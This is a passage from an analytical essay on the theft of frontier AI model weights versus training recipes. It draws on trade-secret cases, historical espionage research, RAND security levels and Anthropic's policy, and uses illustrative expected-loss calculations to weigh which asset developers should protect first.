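Li may have described confidential work in a presentation during his job interview. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer quoted by Beck Reed Riden, thought it would still be very hard to argue that OpenAI used anything he took. Lin considered only whether xAI's allegations could support a lawsuit, so no court has examined whether xAI's code would have helped OpenAI. OpenAI was also unlikely to benefit, since it already had a training recipe at least as good as xAI's.

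Lin's second ruling matters more for know-how than for code. She held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Ding had told Yuan much the same thing about knowledge and documents. An engineer who remembers which experiments failed can take that memory to a competitor, and a court will usually have trouble separating it from ordinary skill. A rival with money can therefore lawfully get some of the recipe by hiring the people who wrote it. Eight people leaving one laboratory for another at about the same time may carry more useful knowledge than a stolen hard drive, though nobody has measured this.

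### Bombs, factories and fighter aircraft

The AI cases never got far enough to test whether documents are useful without people. Older research on weapons and industry tested this, but on technologies that a thief has to physically build.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. Designers told them that computer simulations did not capture everything about a nuclear explosion, and that learning when to trust the results took years of working alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if laboratories stopped designing weapons and nobody trained successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make them.

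Their historical evidence is that later nuclear weapons programmes were slow even with good information. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos during the war, yet took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested a copy in August 1949.

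These dates don't isolate the effect of missing know-how, because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either takes enormous factories. The Soviet programme was short of uranium at first. A copy of the stolen design also worked at the first attempt, which suggests that a strong team with good documents can achieve a lot.

In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory thought would probably work. They didn't have to build it, and they could ask Livermore's experts how a proposed test would turn out. Even so, the experiment shows that capable outsiders can replace more of the designers' knowledge than MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews suggest.

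In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson used the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which logged the information its informants supplied from 1970 to 1989. They compared productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) in West and East Germany, and found that the gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. They estimated that without espionage the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been about 13% larger.

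That is a real return from documents, but East Germany stayed far behind. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items. The industries that gained most were already closer to the West German level, which fits the case of the Mercor data, which would be most useful to a firm slightly behind the frontier. It also fits Ding's troubles in a company with three employees.

The estimate has weaknesses. East German output figures are unreliable because planners, not buyers, set prices, so productivity is hard to compare with the West's. Officials may also have directed spies to industries they were about to invest in anyway, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson's result held when they checked it against other forms of technology transfer, but statistical controls cannot fully establish what the planners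 intended.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) are more pessimistic about what theft can achieve in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They compared two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany was building Dreadnought-type battleships within a few years of Britain. China reportedly succeeded in hacking American defence companies, but its J-20 stealth fighter entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and they judged it still inferior.

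"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" attributes China's difficulty in copying advanced weapons to their complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and around 300,000 by the 2010s, and they all have to work together in extreme conditions. Much of what makes this possible is experience spread across large organisations, which no single document or employee holds. China had particular trouble with jet engines, because a factory can't learn to cast a turbine blade from a drawing alone.

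Two cases alone can't establish the role of complexity, because Germany in 1906 was already Britain's industrial equal, while China started far behind. Gilli and Gilli also had to judge secret aircraft from public information. China has since fitted the J-20 with Chinese engines, so the barrier delayed China but didn't stop it.

### What carries over to software

Most of the difficulty in these histories was in making something. China's hackers, for example, could not download a finished F-22. A thief with a weight file doesn't have to make anything, because the copy is identical to the original and performs the same on suitable hardware.

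Like stolen weights, the code and data in a stolen training recipe are exact copies, but the thief has to run them on different machines to produce a new model.

| What slowed earlier copiers | Running stolen weights | Training with a stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing to fine tolerances | does not arise | does not arise for code and data |
| Adapting to different equipment | moderate, mostly writing software to run the model | serious, since the code expects the developer's own cluster |
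| Judgement when something goes wrong | seldom needed | needed throughout a long run |
| Slow or costly tests | few needed | cheap on small models, expensive at full size |

The training recipe is still easier to copy than a fighter jet or a nuclear bomb. An engineer who changes a training setting can often see the effect on a small model within hours, and no treaty or shortage of plutonium prevents another attempt. The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied learned from tests that cost millions of dollars each. But small runs can mislead, and a thief who tried DeepSeek's method only on the small models where it first failed might have abandoned it.

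Gilli and Gilli's argument about organisations probably carries over to the largest training runs, which involve tens of thousands of chips, many teams and software that only one company uses. The employer that worried Google's engineers would not adapt elsewhere was describing the same problem from the engineers' side. However, public tools such as Prime Intellect's now handle much of this work, and stealth aircraft makers never had comparable public tools.

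### A stolen model as a member of staff

None of the older studies considered a stolen object that could help the thief understand it. A frontier model can write training code, read logs and propose experiments, so it may do some of the work of the engineers a thief lacks. If so, the weights would provide some of the know-how even if the thief recovered no training data.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of this work their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. A model may overrate work done by a similar model, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The rise over six months is more informative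 than the level, provided the ratings didn't become more lenient over that period.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reporting that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the tasks the agents completed successfully in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed a person to intervene.

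AI agents did less well in an independent test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

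Two projects are a very small sample, the judges were people whose own work the agents were trying to match, and newer models have come out since. Still, the division between engineering and research judgement is plausible, and it resembles what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard from weapons designers. The agents could do the parts of the job that instructions describe well, but fell short in deciding what was worth doing and whether the result was convincing.

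A thief needs less of that judgement than a scientist does, because someone rebuilding a post-training recipe is trying to match what another company has already achieved, often with methods that company has published, and can check the result on a benchmark. The agents in Kirgis's test failed at open-ended research, which a thief needs mainly to get ahead of the developer. Rebuilding a recipe still takes some judgement about failed runs, and *RSI-Prime*'s agents have so far managed only the routine part, on a small model.

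The effect on the thief's delay depends on how much of the work is engineering. Let T be the time to rebuild the recipe, f the share of it that agents can speed up, and s how many times faster they make that share. The new time is

T′ = T × (f/s + 1 − f).

Suppose a team with stolen base weights needs nine months to build a competitive coding agent, and agents make two thirds of the work four times faster. Then T′ is 9 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 4.5 months. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the team would still need three months to wait for training runs and make decisions that the agents can't make well. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows why a model that does "all the engineering" doesn't remove the whole delay.

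Several things reduce what a stolen model would contribute. Claude's 26% comes from inside Anthropic, where it works on Anthropic's code, with its tools and records of past experiments, and expert staff check the output. A copy in a thief's data centre would have none of these, and it would know about the company's failed experiments only if Anthropic had trained it on them. Thousands of copies doing research would also compete for chips with the training runs they are supposed to improve, so a thief short of chips would have to choose between the two.

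The thief can also get similar help without stealing a model, by downloading a capable open one or, in most countries, paying for a leading closed one. The theft adds only the difference between the stolen model and the best one the thief could otherwise use. That difference is largest for an unreleased model, the case Banerjee thought most valuable. It is smaller for a model already on sale, although a private copy has the clear advantage of keeping the thief's requests hidden from the developer. A thief who asked the commercial version of Claude to debug code stolen from Anthropic would be sending that code to Anthropic.

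A base checkpoint can't help with any of this until the thief has post-trained it. A thief who also stole a finished checkpoint could use that model to work on the base and as a good teacher for it.

Capable models also make stolen documents more valuable. Ding had thousands of pages and three employees. A similar thief today could have an open model explain the pages and write a first version of the software for different chips. The model wouldn't supply the experience behind the documents, and nobody has tested this approach on real trade secrets, but reading and adapting unfamiliar code is one of the things current agents do best. Documents about this kind of software are probably more useful without the people who wrote them than they used to be.

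### How long the barrier lasts, and for whom

Know-how was never much of a barrier to using a finished model. A criminal group that steals one needs machines and someone who can operate them, and AI agents already make such an operator easier to find.

The barrier is also low for companies that already train large models, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. With stolen frontier weights, they might need a few months to learn how to train them further, and agents may cut this to weeks for routine work. They would still lack the leading laboratory's newest unpublished methods. Hiring people who know those methods is the most reliable way to get them, and a model trained before the methods existed can't supply them.

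Know-how matters most for the group in between, governments or companies with money and some chips but no experienced AI laboratory. In 2023 such an actor could do little with a base model beyond the kind of fine-tuning that produced Alpaca. Today it might need a year or more to turn stolen base weights into a competitive agent, and help from models should make the largest difference here. If the trend in Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures continues, a reasonable guess is that routine post-training will stop being a serious obstacle for this group within one to two years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but the intern's need for help suggests that date could slip.

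Keeping up with the frontier is harder than catching up once. The developer has the same model as the thief, usually a newer one as well, and more chips to run them on. Making expertise easier to get would therefore help the thief rebuild what the developer has already done, but it might not shorten the developer's lead on what comes next. As expertise becomes easier to get, computing power and access to each new checkpoint will account for more of that lead.

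## Can protecting recipes replace protecting checkpoints?

A developer with a limited security budget has to decide how much to spend on protecting the weights and how much on the recipe. Guarding the recipe looks attractive if most thieves could do little with a stolen checkpoint before it went out of date. RAND has published a protection scheme for each, and comparing them shows how hard a recipe is to guard and why RAND doesn't treat recipe protection as an alternative to guarding the weights.

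### RAND's two schemes

RAND limited its first scheme, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), to the theft of weights, partly because of their value to a thief. Weights combine the results of all the costly inputs to training. To misuse them, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights file.

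Weights are also easier to guard than the architecture or the training data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so the developer has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Few people need access to the file, because staff and customers can use the model through software that doesn't reveal the weights. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

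At the second of RAND's five security levels and above, developers must keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many ways of stealing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be impossible to isolate know-how this completely. Researchers write code on their own machines, discuss results in chat and show slides to managers. The 2026 scheme lists 44 ways of stealing insights, including six that the weight scheme left out, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting an employee to reveal a secret in conversation. The experts consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, careless system settings and former employees. A company's own AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant with access to all the code can show researchers work they were not supposed to see.

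In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) estimated that a thief has to move about 2 terabytes to take a frontier model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte, a paragraph of text, to take a useful share of a month's best secrets. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but by these figures it is two billion. Spread over a month, 2 terabytes is a steady 6 megabits per second, roughly what it takes to stream a film in high definition. A developer therefore has to limit the traffic leaving its data centres very tightly, which is possible, but such limits can't stop an employee from remembering a paragraph.

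In both schemes, each higher level corresponds to a stronger attacker. The budgets below come from Dean's summary of RAND's scale, and the last column gives examples of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to protect insights. A compartment is a group of people and files kept separate so that no single person knows everything.

| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation | Added for insights |
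|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | up to $1,000 | software that detects intruders on key machines |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | crime syndicates, insiders | up to $1 million | formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of staff's computer use |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million | systems cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, limits on travel |
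| 5 | top-priority operations by the strongest states | up to $1 billion | no remote work, government-style vetting, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels cost little, and the third begins to slow research. The last two would change how a company operates, and some of their measures may need government help. The experts disagreed about whether these two levels would be worthwhile. Those from the intelligence services mostly thought shielded rooms were essential for defending against a state, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

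Each insight level includes every measure from the weight level with the same number, so a developer can choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, but not the reverse. A developer that wants to keep its recipe from a state's hackers has to protect its weights from them as well.

One reason for this arrangement is that protecting insights and protecting weights involve much of the same work. At the lowest level, most of the measures for insights repeat those for weights. A company that has vetted its staff, divided its network and locked down its research computers to protect a recipe would probably save little by leaving its weights exposed. Weights also reveal some of the insights behind them, but this is a weaker reason because the experiments on OLMo 2 recovered training data but not methods.

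RAND's researchers do not say whether any of this is worth the cost. They leave each developer to judge the value of its own insights, and mention Dean's forecast as an example of the numerical approach they chose not to take.

### Which asset to protect first

Sella Nevo, who helped write both RAND reports, discussed the value of stolen weights in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He called the other things a thief needs, such as the architecture and some skill in machine learning, "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. On competition between countries, he accepted that a stolen model becomes outdated, but thought it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. His main worry was that someone would use the model to do something terrible, which a better model a few months later would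 not prevent.

The evidence from Miqu and gpt-oss supports Nevo's claim about finished models. He seems to have had only those in mind, since he talked about a thief fine-tuning away the safeguards the developer had trained in. A thief with a base model has more to replace than Nevo allowed for.

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without the recipe, but that the leading laboratories were already working out the methods for far more powerful systems. He therefore wanted the strictest protection for secrets years before weights needed it. He estimated that the secrets were worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He made an exception for the weights of a model that can do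 AI research by itself, because China could use them immediately to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind.

Aschenbrenner's argument is about which protection should come first, and he did not think that guarding secrets would make it safe to neglect weights. He wanted work on protecting weights from a state to start immediately too, because it requires new hardware and differently designed data centres. By his account, Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own scale from 0 to 4, although he thought it might have the best security of any laboratory.

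His estimate of what secrets are worth has not held up well in the one case that outsiders can check. He expected the next big advance to come from methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and secrecy to keep American laboratories well ahead. Yet secrecy about the method behind o1 held DeepSeek back for only four months, though copied answers may have helped DeepSeek. Other secrets may have lasted longer without outsiders knowing.

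Like Aschenbrenner, Dean thinks secrets matter a great deal, but he expects companies to protect them later than weights because they are harder to protect. In his scenario, the leading American company's weights are safe from criminals and insiders in 2026, but China still steals its best model in early 2027. The company reaches the highest security level for weights by the end of that year, and for secrets only in 2028. By then it has cut the number of people who know its most recent secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. The forecast dates involve a lot of guesswork, but the reasoning about how many people know the secrets is useful.

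Dean assumes that about 0.5% of key employees leak, a rate he bases on the spies in the Manhattan Project. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of n people leaks is 0.995ⁿ. That is less than 1% for 1,000 people, 37% for 200 and 61% for 100. Nevo made a similar calculation for weights in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 people could read the file and each had a 98% chance of not leaking it, the chance of a leak would be almost two thirds.

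A developer can cut the number of people who can read the weights to almost none, because hardly anyone's work requires it. It can't restrict knowledge of its training methods as tightly, because researchers need to know a method to improve it.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, concludes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies should concentrate on protecting weights. He expects that protecting a large share of secrets would do too much harm, mainly by slowing research. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so a measure that halved a company's speed would be unacceptable. Requiring a security clearance for everyone would also exclude many foreign staff whom American companies can't do without. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the highest RAND level, also expected strict compartments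 to reduce productivity too much, and called secrets much harder to protect than weights.

Brundage adds that secrets are valuable only because companies use them on computing hardware, to produce better weights or to use weights more effectively. This is true, but it is a weak reason to neglect secrets, because a rival that already has the hardware can use a stolen method to produce better weights. Similarly, DeepSeek's recipe improved the open models that others trained with it.

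A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security may lose to its rivals if it does so alone. Aschenbrenner argues that if all American companies accepted it, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage instead of none. But the slowdown would achieve very little if the secrets leaked anyway, or if foreign companies discovered them independently within months.

Much of the disagreement is about how many people need to know a secret. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough, while Dean counts about 1,000 people with fairly broad access. Both could be right, in which case compartments could keep the details from most of the 1,000 without stopping their work. It is harder to say how much researchers learn from other people's projects, which nobody has measured.

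### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more emphasis on protecting weights. The version that took effect on 8 July recommends measures for the whole industry at each level of dangerous capability. Once a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two higher thresholds, one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind and one for models that could replace Anthropic's own research staff or greatly speed up AI progress.

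Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans are less specific. It will keep or improve its existing protections, fund unconventional security research, and maintain central logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for signs of security threats and insider misconduct.

None of the recommended security levels applies to training methods. That makes sense for the weapons thresholds, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs a working model. It makes less sense for automated research, because Anthropic worries that rapid progress could upset the balance of power between states, and a stolen training method could contribute to that too.

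Anthropic has nevertheless planned to guard its methods. Its non-binding security plan from October 2024, included on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), uses each employee's role to determine their access to sensitive material, including "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). The rules for weights are stricter. Access is temporary and requires a written reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key. This looks much like RAND's example of a company that protects its weights more strongly than its insights.

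In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was applying at the time, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's experts were most concerned about these people when it came to protecting insights. The same month, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were between RAND's second and third security levels, and that some were well below that.

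### The loss each protection leaves

RAND's researchers and Anthropic don't put numbers on the choice. The invented table in the first section can serve as a model, with the addition of how likely each theft is. Let p_W be the probability that someone steals the weights, p_R the probability that someone steals the recipe, and p_WR the probability that the same thief gets both. The expected loss in months of lead is

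E = p_W · V(W) + p_R · V(R) + p_WR · C,

where C is the complementarity, the extra loss when a thief holds both. Take p_W = 0.3 and p_R = 0.5, again invented, with the recipe more likely to leak because it is harder to guard. If the two thefts are independent, p_WR is 0.15. For the finished model in the first section, E = 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 = 5.35 months.

Perfectly protecting the recipe removes the second and third terms, leaving an expected loss of 2.4 months. Perfectly protecting the weights removes the first and third terms, leaving 2.5 months. Either one removes slightly more than half of the expected loss.

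Protecting either the recipe or the weights removes the complementarity term, the extra value of having both, so that term can't be a reason to prefer one protection to the other. The claim that weights need the recipe is as good an argument for guarding the weights as for guarding the recipe, though people often use it to argue for guarding the recipe. Protecting the recipe always leaves p_W · V(W), the probability of losing the weights multiplied by what they are worth alone.

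Protecting the recipe is more likely to work for a base model. The second column below assumes that the base weights are worth 2 months alone and 16 months with the recipe, which is even more favourable to recipe protection than the base model in the first section. In the third column, public methods and data recovered from a finished model raise the value of the base weights alone to 6 months.

| Months of lead | Finished model | Base model | Base model, with public methods and recovered data |
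|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if only the weights leak | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss if only the recipe leaks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss if both leak | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| **Expected loss** | 5.35 | 4.45 | 5.05 |
| Left if nobody can steal the recipe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Left if nobody can steal the weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second column, guarding the recipe perfectly removes 87% of the loss, which makes it nearly a substitute for guarding the weights. In the third, it removes only 64%. The developer does nothing differently and the recipe is just as safe, but outsiders have become better at managing without it.

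Perfect protection isn't possible, so it is more realistic to compare small improvements. Lowering the probability of weight theft by 10 percentage points reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × (V(W) + p_R · C), and lowering the probability of recipe theft by the same amount reduces it by 0.1 × (V(R) + p_W · C). For the finished model, the reduction is 0.95 months for protecting the weights and 0.59 for protecting the recipe. For the base model, whose weights are worth 2 months on their own, protecting the recipe helps more, with a reduction of 0.77 months against 0.65 for the weights.

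That last result depends on the recipe being fairly safe. Dean's spy rate implies a probability of recipe theft closer to 0.9 than to 0.5 for a company of 1,000 people. At 0.9, a 10-point improvement for the base weights saves 1.01 months, more than the 0.77 for the recipe. A recipe that will probably leak is a reason to guard base weights more carefully, because whoever steals them is likely to have the recipe already.

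The assumption that weight theft and recipe theft are independent is also doubtful, because a thief who can reach the weights has often passed through systems that hold code and documents. If everyone who stole the weights also got the recipe, p_WR would be 0.3, and the finished model's expected loss would rise to 5.8 months. Perfect recipe protection would still leave an expected loss of 2.4 months.

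### When guarding the recipe is enough

What recipe protection leaves depends on two things: what the thief can do with the weights immediately, and how soon it can rebuild the recipe. The first section gave the bound V(W) ≥ V(W and R) − T, where T is the time needed to rebuild the recipe. V(W and R) is how many months the two assets together bring the thief forward. It is also roughly how long the thief would otherwise have needed to get that far, so call it L, the useful life of the stolen model to that thief. If U is the value of running the weights unchanged, then

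loss left by recipe protection ≥ p_W × (the larger of U and L − T).

Protecting the recipe can replace protecting the weights only while the weights alone are worth little (U is small) and a thief can't rebuild the recipe within the model's useful life (T is about as long as L, or longer). If either condition fails, stolen weights could still cause the developer a substantial loss, even if it keeps the recipe secret.

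The bound also shows how demanding the second condition is. In the table, L is 16 months, so rebuilding the recipe must take at least 14 months for the base model alone to be worth only 2. If tools and public methods cut the rebuilding time from 14 months to 10, the base model alone could be worth 6 months to the thief, triple the loss that recipe protection would otherwise leave.

L may be shorter in practice. AISI found that open models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, and less in 2026, so a thief who would settle for an open model gains at most that much time by stealing. Suppose L is 8 months. A government without an experienced AI laboratory might need a year to post-train a stolen base model, and by then an open model would be as good. A company that could do the work in three months would still gain at least five months. In the government's case, the developer is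 protected partly by the availability of open models, and would have lost little even if the recipe had leaked too.

### Finished, base and research models

For a finished model, U is large, so the first condition fails. Nobody needed Mistral's recipe to use Miqu, and OpenAI's own specialist training made gpt-oss little more useful to a misuser. Guarding the recipe can make it harder for a thief to build the next model, but it can't stop anyone from using the stolen one. A finished model is also the hardest checkpoint to isolate. RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online all the time, which rules out disconnecting the machines, the simplest defence.

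For a base model, U is small, and whether protecting the recipe is enough depends on the thief's skill. It might be enough against a criminal group, or a state that has money but no good AI company, but not against a company that has its own post-training recipe and so has little to rebuild. Such companies, or a state that gives them the weights, are also the most likely users of a stolen frontier base model.

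Neglecting a base model's security would save little in any case. No customer uses the model, so the developer can keep it off the internet and let researchers train from it inside the data centre. Brundage points out that companies already let customers fine-tune some models without giving them the weights, and the developer's own staff could use the same kind of interface.

Relying on recipe protection works worst for an unreleased model that does AI research. It is a finished checkpoint, so U is large. It can also help the thief work out the recipe, which shortens T for everything else the thief has, so the weights and the recipe may be partial substitutes. If the weights are worth 14 months alone, the recipe 5 and the two together 16, then with the same theft probabilities the expected loss is 4.2 + 2.5 − 0.45 = 6.25 months. Perfect recipe protection would still leave a loss of 4.2 months,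 or 67%.

Aschenbrenner's exception is therefore right, and it may apply sooner than he expected, given how much research Anthropic and OpenAI say their models now do. The developer has one advantage in this case, since a model with no public users needs fewer outside connections. The developer can also limit the use of its secret methods as training data, which RAND's researchers list at their second level.

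### How a laboratory could measure this

A developer can estimate T by experiment instead of relying on invented numbers, because it has both the checkpoints and the recipe. It could give a team one of its base checkpoints and a budget that a rival could afford. The team would use only published methods, public data and free software, with no access to the company's code, its post-training data or the people who wrote its recipe. Every month, the developer would compare the team's model with its own finished one, preferably on long tasks that involve using tools, because public recipes already do well on mathematics. The time the team takes to catch up is an estimate of T.

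OpenAI's gpt-oss test was nearly the reverse, since it started from a finished model and added the developer's own methods. A leading laboratory could run both kinds of test because it has far more computing power than Prime Intellect used.

The same team could measure several other cells of the table. If it also received samples from the finished model, its improvement would show how much of the recipe the weights reveal. Letting it use the developer's best model as an assistant would show how much a thief gains from stealing a finished checkpoint along with the base. A second team could apply the company's real recipe to the best public base model to estimate what the recipe is worth without the weights.

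The main problem is choosing the people. The company's own researchers know which experiments failed, so they would catch up too quickly and make the recipe look easier to replace than it is. New recruits or outside contractors would be better, but they could be less skilled than the engineers a state would assign, which would make the recipe look too hard to replace. The test also gives more people access to a valuable checkpoint, so the developer should run it inside its data centre, through tools that let the team train the model without reading the file.

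The probabilities of theft, p_W for the weights and p_R for the recipe, are harder to estimate. Companies already hire specialists to attack their systems, and a developer could have them try to steal the weights and the recipe separately. To get the recipe, the testers would also have to try the methods RAND's experts feared most, such as getting staff to talk at a conference or in a fake job interview. If they failed, that would be weak evidence that a state with a thousand people and several years would fail too. But if testers with a small budget got the recipe and never reached the weights, p_R would clearly be higher than p_W, and there would be good reason to doubt a plan that relied on keeping the recipe secret.

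The developer should write down in advance which result would change its spending, and publish it. OpenAI did not do this with its biology thresholds for gpt-oss. A company that claims its recipe protects its base weights could publish a testable version of the claim, for example that a capable outside team would need more than a year to match its finished model. It would also have to repeat the test for each model generation, because better public methods and more capable AI agents should keep shortening T.
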